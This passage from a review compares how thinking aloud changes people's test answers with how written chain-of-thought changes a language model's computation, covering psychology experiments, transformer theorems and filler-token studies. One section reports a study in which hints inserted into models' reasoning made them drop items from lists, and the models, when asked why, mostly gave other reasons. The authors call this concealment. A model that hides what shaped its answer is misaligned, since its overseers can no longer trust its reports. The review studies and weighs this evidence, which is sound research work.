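| Raven's matrices | 35.8 s | 38.4 s | 7% | 17 and 16 |

Only the increases for anagrams and gambles were individually statistically reliable. Thinking aloud did not reliably change the share of anagrams solved, but at the speeds in the table, someone thinking aloud would get through about 30% fewer in ten minutes. A developer who runs think-alouds without a time limit would not see this loss, or the guessing and skipping that candidates might do when short of time.

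Only on the gambles did thinking aloud make people both reliably slower and reliably more accurate, as one would expect if they were taking more care. On mental addition they were slightly slower and also made more mistakes, so the extra time does not mean that people were trading speed for accuracy.

Talking may also affect how people judge time. In *Thinking Aloud Influences Perceived Time*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2015) had 32 people solve a code-breaking task 24 times each, with half of the people thinking aloud. The silent participants overestimated how long they had taken by 94% on average, and those thinking aloud by 47%. Someone who thinks aloud might therefore pace themselves differently on a test without a visible clock, although Hertzum and Holmegaard did not study tests.

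### Talking and being heard

Double and Birney point out that people who think aloud often have an experimenter in the room and a recorder running. If the silent controls work alone, any difference in scores could just as easily come from being observed as from talking.

To control for the presence of a researcher, Byrd and colleagues had everyone in the first study stay at the research table until they finished. The researcher's presence therefore cannot explain or hide a difference between the groups. But only the participants who thought aloud exposed their reasoning, including their mistakes, to the researcher.

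Russo and colleagues suspect that this exposure helped people on the gambles by making them less willing to skip the tedious multiplication. They cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim (1987), in which people who were publicly accountable for their predictions about others' personalities were more accurate than people who stayed anonymous.

Other results from the four-task experiment make this explanation more plausible. In some conditions, students solved each problem silently and reported their thoughts only afterward. Their accuracy also changed, mostly in the same direction as when they thought aloud, and speech cannot have directly caused this change. They may have worked differently because they knew they would have to report. But they could also review their method after every problem, and may have learned from doing so. Russo and colleagues stress that they are speculating about the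 causes.

Whether the talking or the audience changed the answers makes little difference to someone using think-alouds to validate a test, because exam candidates do not talk or have an audience. The distinction matters more for Ericsson and Simon's theory, because if people concentrate harder because somebody is listening, that is not clear evidence against it.

Participants themselves describe both kinds of influence. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) analyzed comments from 44 people who had thought aloud while spending half an hour searching the web and taking notes on how gut bacteria affect health. A moderator sat in the room and told them to keep talking if they fell silent. Afterward, the participants wrote about how thinking aloud had affected their approach.

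Choi and Arguello sorted the comments into 21 kinds of effect, 14 positive and seven negative. Ten people found thinking aloud unfamiliar or unnatural, eight said it divided their attention, and seven said it cost them time. Five said it helped them focus, and five said it helped them remember what they had read. Some effects were opposites. Four people said talking kept them on track, while another said it sent them off on tangents. Only three mentioned feeling observed, and one of them took the research more seriously "so I didn't sound stupid."

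Several people also said that talking made them question why they were searching the way they were, or notice that they had no goal in mind. The moderator had not asked for reasons, so these people seem to have moved on their own from voicing their thoughts to examining them. If that is common, researchers cannot ensure plain thinking aloud just by giving the right instructions.

The study had no silent control group, so it cannot show whether any of these effects were real. People were comparing their search with a silent search they had not done, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give little reason to trust such comparisons. The questionnaire may also have encouraged people to look for effects, since it first asked whether they agreed that thinking aloud had "greatly impacted" their approach. Three people mentioned the observer, but this is similarly weak evidence that the observer did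 not affect the other 41.

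## When describing or explaining helps and when it harms

In the meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better on average than people who worked in silence. But other experiments have found that asking people for descriptions or reasons can make them worse at recognizing a face, learning a category or judging a jam. The effect seems to depend largely on what the request leads people to think about, and whether that helps with the task.

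### Gains from explaining

In the Tower of Hanoi, players may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. They can easily make a move that looks like progress and then have to undo it. Someone who has to justify each move has a reason to look further ahead.

Berardi-Coletta, Dominowski and colleagues (1995) tried to separate this kind of reflection from speech itself. In *Metacognition and Problem Solving*, they had some people only think aloud while solving problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, and asked others about their process, for example how they were deciding what to do next. The people asked about their process did better. This fits Wilder and Harvey's older finding that stating reasons silently helped as much as stating them aloud.

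A newer study of the same puzzle had less encouraging results. Blech (2025), in *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi Problem?*, gave 89 people eight computerized versions of the puzzle. Some worked silently, some thought aloud, and some explained before each move where they were moving a disk and why. Explaining took longer and did not reduce the number of moves overall. People who knew the puzzle needed fewer moves when they explained than in the other two conditions, while beginners needed more. Blech suggests that beginners could not work out a strategy and compose explanations at the same time.

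The evidence for this split is weak. The effect of the instructions differed reliably between the two groups, but neither the gain among experienced people nor the loss among beginners was reliable by itself. Blech waited until people had finished the puzzle to ask how well they knew it, so those who had done well may have rated themselves as more familiar with it. In a larger follow-up with 153 people, *Learning to Solve the Tower of Hanoi*, she again expected explaining to help, but it did not.

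The case for explaining is stronger when the aim is to learn. Educational researchers call it self-explanation when learners work out how parts of the material connect or why a step in a solution is valid. Across 69 results from 64 research reports, learners prompted to do this scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than learners without prompts. That gain would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 71st percentile.

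However, these studies measured what people had learned, not whether explaining an item changed their answer to it. A student who explains why the cupcake recipe needs 15 batches may do better on a similar problem next week, whether or not the explanation changes her answer today. A test developer therefore can't use the average gain of 0.55 to estimate how much asking for explanations would raise scores on the items themselves. Learning is also a risk in think-aloud interviews, because a student who learns something by explaining the third item may solve the seventh differently, even if the interviewer asks nothing about the seventh.

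### Words that fit the material badly

Most people recognize faces much better than they can describe them. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face can make it harder to recognize later, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. After watching a video of a bank robber, people who wrote a description of him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than people who did an unrelated writing task.

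Later studies tended to find smaller effects, and many had few participants. Psychologists in 31 laboratories therefore repeated the experiment with the same materials, following plans registered in advance (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*). Participants watched a 44-second video of a staged robbery. Half then spent five minutes describing the robber's face in as much detail as they could, while the other half listed countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword puzzle, everyone looked at photographs of eight men, including the robber, and either picked one or said the robber was not there. Those who had described him were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7).

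The organizers had accidentally swapped the order of the description and the crossword. After a laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the teams ran the intended version, in which participants did the crossword first and described the robber just before the lineup. This time, describing him lowered accuracy by 16 points (12 to 20), and those who wrote a description did worse in all 22 laboratories.

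Swapping the tasks changed both the time from the event to the description and the time from the description to the lineup, so it is unclear why the order mattered so much. The description may do more harm when it comes long after the event or right before the lineup. Alogna and colleagues point out that the difference matters to the police, because witnesses often describe a suspect some time after the crime but rarely just before a lineup.

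A single study would miss the 4-point loss. When the description came first, none of the 31 laboratories could distinguish the difference from zero with its own data.

One explanation for the harm is that phrases such as "thin nose" and "short brown hair" fit thousands of faces, and people who have just described a face rely on them too much. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) review some evidence for this. Describing faces or colors impaired people's memory of them, but describing a spoken statement, which words can capture well, slightly improved memory of it. The harm to face recognition also shrank when people had little time to choose. This suggests that people still had the visual memory but let the description override it when they had more time.

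Asking people to describe the robber clearly changed their answers in the replications, but it may have made them more cautious about choosing anyone rather than damaged their memory of his face. When people who had described him made a mistake, they were less likely than the others to pick an innocent man and more likely to answer that the robber was absent. The robber was in every lineup, so extra caution could only lower their scores. In a lineup without the robber, the same caution would protect innocent people. Alogna and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that use both kinds of lineup.

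### Attention drawn to what people can say

A ship's porthole is 4 meters above the waterline, and the tide is rising 1 meter an hour. How long will the water take to reach the porthole? It never will, because the ship rises with the tide, but many people start by dividing 4 by 1. Psychologists call this an insight problem, meaning that the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly once the solver sees the problem differently.

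Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argue that solvers reach such solutions partly through processes they cannot report. The fact they need, that ships float, has to come from long-term memory, and they have little control over when they recall it. People who have to talk tend to work with what is already in mind, such as the 4 and the 1, and this may keep them from recalling the missing fact.

In their first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems. After two minutes the experimenter interrupted them, and some wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem while others worked on a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%, although the writers had spent an extra minute and a half thinking about each problem. Because a break can help people solve puzzles, the second experiment added a group who worked without interruption.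 This group solved 51% of the problems, compared with 48% for the crossword group and 37% for the writers, so the gap between the writers and the crossword group was due to the harm done by writing rather than any benefit from the break.

Part of the difference between the writers and the crossword group appeared in the first two minutes, before anyone had written about that problem. This early difference was not statistically reliable. If it was real, students may have worked differently because they expected to report, as Russo and colleagues suspected of their own participants.

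Those students were writing about their strategies, so Ericsson and Simon would not have been surprised that their performance changed. The third and fourth experiments challenge their theory more because the students only had to think aloud, without planning what to say. In both, thinking aloud greatly reduced success on insight problems but made almost no difference on ordinary ones, which people can solve step by step. In the fourth experiment, success fell by 35 points on insight problems and by less than 2 points on ordinary ones.

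Some students in the fourth experiment also got a hint that they might need to abandon their first approach. Among these students, talking reduced success by 22 points on insight problems and 29 points on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues had not predicted the loss on ordinary problems. They suggest that the hint made students search for tricks in problems that had none. If so, the harm from talking depends on how a person approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself.

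These two experiments used only three insight problems, which Schooler and colleagues chose because they had shown the largest effects in the earlier experiments. The 35-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the loss on insight problems in general.

#### Insight or pictures?

In *Verbalization and Problem Solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty also object that at least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. In one of the spatial problems, solvers have to turn a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three of them. Talking may have interfered with picturing the coins rather than with insight.

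To separate the two, they gave 80 students 32 problems: eight verbal insight, eight spatial insight, eight ordinary verbal and eight ordinary spatial. Half the students thought aloud, after practicing on both insight and ordinary problems. The table shows the share of problems solved within four minutes, excluding a few that almost everyone or almost no one solved.

| Type of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
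|---|---|---|
| Verbal insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal ordinary | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial ordinary | 41% | 35% |

The effect of talking differed reliably between spatial and verbal problems, but not between insight and ordinary ones. Gilhooly and colleagues report that talking lowered the success rate on 14 of the 16 spatial problems and 3 of the 16 verbal ones. The rates they print show a drop on only 12 of the spatial problems, but the contrast is still clear.

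This experiment had twice as many students per group as Schooler and colleagues' and many more problems, so it should have detected a loss anywhere near 35 points on insight problems. Gilhooly and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one by Fleck and Weisberg and the other by Weisberg, that found no effect of thinking aloud on insight problems. Ericsson and Simon blamed Schooler and colleagues' instructions, which told students to voice "anything you read." This may have led students to reread the problem and become more attached to their first interpretation.

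Researchers still dispute when verbalizing helps and when it harms. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025), 120 students each worked on one problem, either silently or while talking, with 30 students in each condition. The insight problem showed a deer made of five lines, and students had to move one line so that the deer looked in another direction. Of the silent students, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked. The ordinary problem was a sum in which each letter stood for a number, and the success rate was 30% for silent students and 80% for those who talked.

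Differences of 44 and 50 points are unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups of 30. But the deer problem uses a picture and the sum does not, so the experiment has the same confound that Gilhooly and colleagues had identified. With only one problem of each kind, we can't tell whether insight or imagery made the difference. Macchi and colleagues also write that their students had to explain the procedure they were using, which is directed verbalization and may account for some of the large gain on the sum.

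The harm probably doesn't come from speaking aloud itself. Macchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ball and others (2015) in which people who repeated a fixed series of numbers aloud did better on spatial insight problems than people who worked in silence. Those who thought aloud did about as well as the silent group. Ball and colleagues suggest that reciting numbers helped by keeping people from talking themselves through the problem.

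There is better evidence that talking interferes with solving spatial problems than that it interferes with insight. The typical loss on spatial problems is probably closer to the 6 or 7 points that Gilhooly and colleagues found than to 35 or 44.

### The search for a general rule

Explaining can also harm learning when the material is easy to put into words. Suppose someone is learning which of two fictional companies owns each of ten vehicles. One company's vehicles are blue and the other's are red, except that one vehicle from each company has the other company's color. A learner who memorizes the vehicles will eventually get all ten right, but one who has to explain why each vehicle belongs to its company will soon notice the color rule and may misclassify the two exceptions by applying it to them too.

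Williams and Lombrozo propose, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, that explaining leads people to interpret what they are learning as part of a broader pattern. This would account for much of the benefit of self-explanation, because most school subjects have patterns to find. If so, explaining should also harm learning when the pattern is unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with two experiments, one on learning categories of objects and one on learning categories of people. Explaining made learning harder when the patterns had exceptions, and learners who explained tended to overlook the cases that did not fit.

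Here the gain and the loss have the same cause, so a researcher can predict which will occur from the structure of the material. Prediction is harder in research on insight, where psychologists disagree about which features of a problem matter. The experiments measured learning, though, and it is less clear how often a search for rules changes the answer to a single test item. It might on a spelling test, where a child who has to explain a word's spelling will look for a rule and could abandon an irregular spelling that she knew by sight.

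### Reasons that are easy to state

Harm is harder to define for preferences, because they usually have no correct answer. Wilson and Schooler (1991) used experts as the standard. As Schooler and colleagues describe the study, students tasted several brands of strawberry jam and rated them, and some wrote down the reasons for their preferences before rating. The ratings of students who wrote nothing agreed quite well with those of taste experts at the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, while the ratings of students who gave reasons showed little agreement.

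Wilson and Schooler concluded that people who have to give reasons base their judgment on whatever they can put into words. A student may find it easier to write that a jam is chunky or very sweet than to write why it tastes good. After writing "chunky," the student gives chunkiness more weight than it had during the tasting.

In support of this, they found that students' ratings closely matched their written opinions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who like a jam will tend both to praise it and to rate it highly. The comparison with the students who gave no reasons is more convincing. Even so, moving away from the experts' opinions isn't necessarily a mistake, because a student who decides on reflection that she dislikes lumps may be right about her own taste.

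The result complicates the earlier argument about whether people know why they prefer something. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. But if people give such a reason before they choose, they may choose in line with it. The reason would then be accurate, but asking for it would have shaped the choice. An interviewer who checked only whether reasons and choices matched would miss this effect.

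A student who has to give reasons too early on a multiple-choice test may likewise switch from an option that "sounds right" to one she finds easier to defend. This would probably lower her score on questions about grammar or idiom, where a fluent speaker's ear is often reliable, but it might raise her score on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

### Ratings of confidence

A request can change answers even when it doesn't ask for any reasoning. In Double and Birney's experiment with older adults, participants gave only a numerical confidence rating after each item on Raven's matrices. Giving these ratings helped confident people and hurt unconfident ones, and this held after the researchers adjusted for differences in reasoning ability. The gains and losses canceled out, so the average score was about the same with and without ratings.

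Double and Birney suspect that the ratings remind people of what they already think of their ability. Confident people may then persevere with hard items, and unconfident people may give up sooner. A later experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Some participants rated their confidence that two squares had the same color, a question unrelated to the reasoning problems. These ratings again affected people differently depending on their self-confidence. The effect disappeared when the question about the squares left out the word "confident." In a second experiment, using "likely" instead of "confident" reduced the effect.

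These results are hard to explain by saying that a rating makes people check their answers, since comparing two squares does not require checking a matrix problem. But Double and Birney offer their account only tentatively, and it does not explain why ratings had little or no effect in studies of general knowledge questions and word-association puzzles. Those studies compared separate experiments, which makes small effects easy to miss.

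Ratings may also change what people are trying to achieve. On a timed reasoning test, people who gave ratings got a larger share of the items they attempted right, but their total scores were no higher. They seem to have concentrated on each item instead of trying to finish the test. In another study, people who gave ratings did better on a reasoning task but remembered its rules less well in a surprise test afterward. The rules had been on the screen throughout the task, so people didn't need to learn them.

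In some memory experiments, people study pairs of words and judge how likely they are to remember each pair. According to a meta-analysis that Double and Birney cite, making these judgments slightly improves memory for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter," but does not affect memory for unrelated ones. Making the judgment probably leads people to think about the connection between related words, which helps them recall the second word later.

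Students who rate their confidence may think about themselves, rather than about the problem as they do when explaining a step. Whether this helps depends on what they believe about themselves, so asking for a confidence rating on the same item can raise one student's score and lower another's.

### What a researcher can predict

Double and Birney propose a general rule for ratings that also fits most of the experiments on describing and explaining. A request tends to help when it draws attention to information useful for the task, and to harm when it draws attention away from that information to something else. To apply the rule, a researcher has to work out what people need to attend to when they answer, and then what the request adds.

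The useful information in a multi-step arithmetic problem is mostly in numbers and words already. Asking students to justify each step should lead them to check their work and catch some errors, as long as they have enough time and are not already struggling to keep track of the numbers. Asking them to describe a shape they must rotate in their heads should hurt their performance, since the description will leave out much of what they need. Asking for explanations about irregular verbs should make students apply the regular pattern too widely.

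Asking a student to explain an answer she has already given can still change her next answer, because she now expects to be asked again. To avoid this, an interviewer could wait until she has finished the whole test, but by then she may have forgotten how she solved the early items.

The rule predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. It doesn't predict that describing a robber would lower accuracy by 4 points in one order and 16 in the other. It also doesn't explain why talking raised success on the letter sum by 50 points, when Gilhooly and colleagues found a gain of only about 7 on ordinary verbal problems.

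Some results do not even go in the expected direction. Explaining moves on the Tower of Hanoi should draw attention to the consequences of each move, but it brought no overall benefit in Blech's experiments. In the study by Gilhooly and colleagues, talking reliably harmed performance on three problems, two of which were verbal. In one of these, lilies double in number every day and cover a lake on day 60, and students must work out when they covered half of it. Putting the doubling into words should make it easier to see that the answer is day 59, but the success rate fell from 70% to 48%. With 32 problems, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

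The third of these problems was a set of items from Raven's matrices, on which the students' success rate fell from 54% to 41%. Russo and colleagues had found no reliable change among students who thought aloud on these puzzles, and Fox and Charness had found a gain of 11 IQ points among older adults. The fall may be due to chance, and the gain came from a small sample. If both are real, thinking aloud on the same kind of puzzle helps some people and hurts others, and we can't use the rule to predict whether it will help or hurt a new test-taker.

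## How written reasoning changes what a model computes

People can add up a column of figures in silence, so asking them to talk changes thinking that would have happened anyway. When a language model writes out its reasoning, the writing is part of the computation that produces the answer, and answering directly leaves that part out.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes this list through a fixed number of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94 layers. Each layer combines a token's numbers with those that the previous layer produced for earlier tokens. The model then uses the last layer's numbers to compute the probabilities for the next token.

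Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, and each layer works only from the results of the layers below it, so the model can perform at most 94 rounds of computation in sequence before it produces the first token of an answer. A longer question adds more to process in each round, but it doesn't add rounds. If the model writes "carry 2" instead of answering, those words become part of the input along with the question, and the next token gets another 94 rounds that can start from the carry. Writing therefore adds serial steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and stores partial results where every later token can use them.

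### One sum, two routes

Suppose a model has to add 347, 586 and 219. If it works column by column, it first writes that 7 + 6 + 9 = 22, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 2. The tens add up to 4 + 8 + 1 + 2 = 15, and the hundreds to 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 11. Each step involves at most four small numbers, and the model can read the carry from its own text. It then only has to copy out the digits to get 1152.

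A direct answer starts with the leftmost digits. The leading 1 is easy to get because the hundreds digits add up to 10 and no carry could raise that to 20. But many models write numbers in chunks of up to three digits, so the first token would be "115". To produce it, the network has to work out in a single pass through its layers that the units carry 2 into the tens and that the tens then carry 1 into the hundreds.

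In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied addition in two small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. While the models were producing the hundreds digit of a sum, their internal numbers contained little information about the units. The models seemed to take a shortcut, estimating the carry from the next column alone. This works for 347 + 586 + 219, because the tens make 13 and will carry 1 whatever comes from the units. If the last number is 269 instead, the tens make 18 and carry 1 or 2 depending on the units. A model using the shortcut would have to guess whether the answer starts with 11 or 12, whereas the written method handles both sums in the same way.

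In sums of two numbers, the shortcut fails when the middle digits add up to 9, and the models' errors were concentrated in those sums. The models got the first digit right about 95% to 98% of the time, close to the 97% that Baeumel and colleagues calculated for the shortcut. That calculation treats every column total as equally likely, but 9 is the most common total of two random digits. The correct figure is about 95%, so Gemma, at 97% to 98%, did slightly better than the shortcut alone would.

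Newer models compute much more when they answer without written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. It got 92% of four-digit multiplications right with its written reasoning switched off.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares chain-of-thought to thinking out loud, because in both cases the expressed steps feed back into the reasoning. But talking can interrupt a person's rehearsal of partial results, as it may have done in mental addition, and writing doesn't interrupt a model in this way. A written "five" also stays available after a spoken one would be gone, so a person working on paper is a closer comparison.

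People and models look more alike on the gambles, where thinking aloud seemed to help. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which models chose between gambles almost entirely rationally when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, their choices were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

### What the theorems prove

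Several mathematical results describe what transformers can compute with and without written steps. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the tasks of evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep each number within one token, they used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock.

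Feng and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, there is a problem length at which no transformer of reasonable size can answer every problem directly. With written steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four are enough for equations. The tasks are hard more because of the number of steps that must be done in sequence than because of the total amount of arithmetic. A model gains what they call "effective depth" by feeding its output back in, and this depth grows in proportion to the length of its written reasoning.

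The impossibility result depends on an assumption about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that a class of shallow circuits called TC<sup>0</sup> can solve. The assumption, which most specialists believe but no one has proved, is that somewhat deeper circuits can solve problems that these cannot.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many written steps a model needs. For example, a model might have to track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, it needs only the latest position and the next swap to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for problems of this kind works in essentially the same way. If the model answers directly, it has to process the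 whole list in one pass, and under the same assumption, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list.

Here the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If it grows much more slowly, as the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little to what the model can solve. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that computer scientists usually consider efficiently solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

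A model could still answer 347 + 586 + 219 directly. The impossibility results apply to models that must get every problem right as the problems grow longer without limit. They don't specify the length at which a particular model will start to fail, and they don't rule out a model that is right 99% of the time. They also don't rule out plain addition, because shallow circuits can add any list of numbers. If a model gets the sum wrong, the more likely reason is that it hasn't learned a good enough method.

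The positive results show only that a suitable transformer exists, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not produce it. Even a model that writes every carry correctly might get its final answer without using them.

Feng and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to use written steps. They trained models on a million examples of each task. When the examples included worked solutions, three layers were enough for almost perfect accuracy. Models trained on the answers alone mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers. But this comparison favors writing, because models given worked solutions can learn from every step instead of only the result.

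*To CoT or Not to CoT?* pooled results from over 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic, which also fits the theory.

### Why many models now write by default

At first, models wrote out their reasoning mostly because a prompt asked them to. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebraic expression that looks complicated but always equals 1. GPT-4o and Claude never got this right when they answered immediately. If the prompt asks for steps, a model can factor the expression and cancel terms until only 1 is left.

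Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models write out their working without such a prompt. In a typical setup, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. If attempts with more working succeed more often, training will make the working more probable, even if developers don't reward the working itself.

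Xiang and colleagues argue that models can't learn to solve hard problems just by imitating published solutions. One problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad has a solution only a few sentences long, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Published solutions leave out failed attempts, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at searching. On one set of competition problems, most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, with the exception of OpenAI's o1 models, which the company had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

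Many models now have a reasoning mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In experiments on people, researchers intervene by asking participants to talk, because people usually take tests in silence, but with a reasoning model researchers have to intervene to stop the writing. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) got direct answers from Kimi K2.5 by inserting an empty block of reasoning before the answer, as if the model had already finished reasoning. A poor direct answer from such a model may therefore reflect the unfamiliar format as well as the missing reasoning.

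### Changing the reasoning to change the answer

A transformer's design guarantees only that the model can use what it has written. To find out whether it does, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose requests for which one item appeared in the answers almost every time, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

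They then inserted a hint into the model's reasoning, written as if the model itself had thought it should leave this item out. Extreme hints gave a hateful reason, such as "I hate human." Plausible hints gave a milder one, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The model continued from there and produced its list, and the researchers then asked it why it hadn't mentioned the item. They tested three models and collected 100 lists per request in each condition, or 45,000 in total.

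| | Lists with the item, no hint | Lists with the item, extreme hint | Lists with the item, plausible hint | Explanations citing the extreme hint | Explanations citing the plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The item appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often with extreme hints, and 56 to 93 points less often with plausible ones. The request was the same each time, so the inserted text must have caused the change. However, the hint was practically an order, and a list of the greatest scientists has no correct answer that might have made the model resist the hint. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning steps, such as carrying a digit in addition, which a model may also be able to compute internally.

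Most of the explanations did not mention the hint, especially when it was extreme. The models gave other reasons, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues counted an explanation as citing the hint only if it gave the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own.

They also report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the total number of lists with a hint. So they seem to have included lists that still contained the item, with no omission to explain. This could make DeepSeek-R1's rates look too low, but it matters little for the Qwen models, which rarely kept the item.

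Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, partly because Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations partly matched patterns they associate with flattery and dishonesty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for flattery. This seems too little evidence to establish concealment. A simpler possibility is that the models gave a reason that would usually explain such an omission, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings. Either way, asking a model for its reasons afterward is much less reliable than reading the trace.

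### Tokens without meaning

If written reasoning helped only by recording partial results, meaningless text in its place should not help. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its text can't record partial results such as a carry.

Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute. But because the researcher fixes the filler tokens in advance, the network can't feed what it computes at one position into the first layer at the next. Filler therefore adds parallel computation without adding serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that with a fixed number of layers and enough filler, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class that also limits direct answers. To solve problems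 outside that class, a model needs written steps or more layers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) confirms that transformers with filler can compute more as their depth increases.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, although small models could use filler to match chain-of-thought on certain tasks after special training. By late 2025, newer models could benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% directly, 51% after filler that counted to 300, and 91% with written reasoning, so filler gave only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Repeating the problem five times worked as well as counting.

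The effect of filler text varies widely with the model, the task and the type of filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested counting from 1 to 100 as filler with 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 percentage points on arithmetic expressions and 10 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on the expressions, and GLM-5 did not reliably gain on either. Lists of animals or colors reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication almost to zero, apparently because they led it to abandon the short answer format.

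Filler may therefore work partly as a cue that changes how a model responds. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, so those positions could not have been working on it. Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication than it did without filler. In a separate training experiment, the same model's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.4% when the researchers deleted a passage of its earlier reasoning. Replacing the passage with a single random token restored the full score, so the model needed something in that position but not the reasoning itself.

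In other cases, models use the filler to work on the problem. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They translated the network's internal numbers at each filler token into the closest matching words or figures. One atomic number tended to appear early in the filler, the other later, and the sum just before the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the two atomic numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

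To check whether the answer depended on the information at the filler tokens, researchers used questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They replaced the model's internal numbers at those tokens with the ones from a question about a different fact. With 100 dots as filler, this typically raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

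Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning in DeepSeek V3, using systems of equations where each value depends on the one before. When the model answered directly without filler, the intermediate values formed one after another in successive layers, all at the position where the answer began. With 25 dots as filler, the values formed in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. On this one task, the dots seem to have given the model more positions in which to carry out its usual direct method, while writing seems to have changed the method.

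## Which model answers change, and by how much

Researchers first got models to write out their reasoning by changing the prompt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put a few problems with worked solutions before the question, and models wrote similar working for the new problem. The same year, Kojima and colleagues got models to do this without examples by adding a phrase such as "think step by step." Both methods greatly improved answers to arithmetic word problems, and many people came to expect written reasoning to improve answers to any question that takes some thought.

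### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

Sprague and colleagues tested this expectation in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2025). They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, each using the same model and dataset in both conditions. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.1% without chain-of-thought and 56.8% with it.

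Researchers who write about reasoning may prefer tasks on which it helps, so published gains could be too high. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own comparison, using 14 models and 20 datasets. The table shows average accuracy across the models. The symbolic datasets are mostly tests of formal logic, and soft reasoning includes short murder mysteries and questions from the American law school entrance test.

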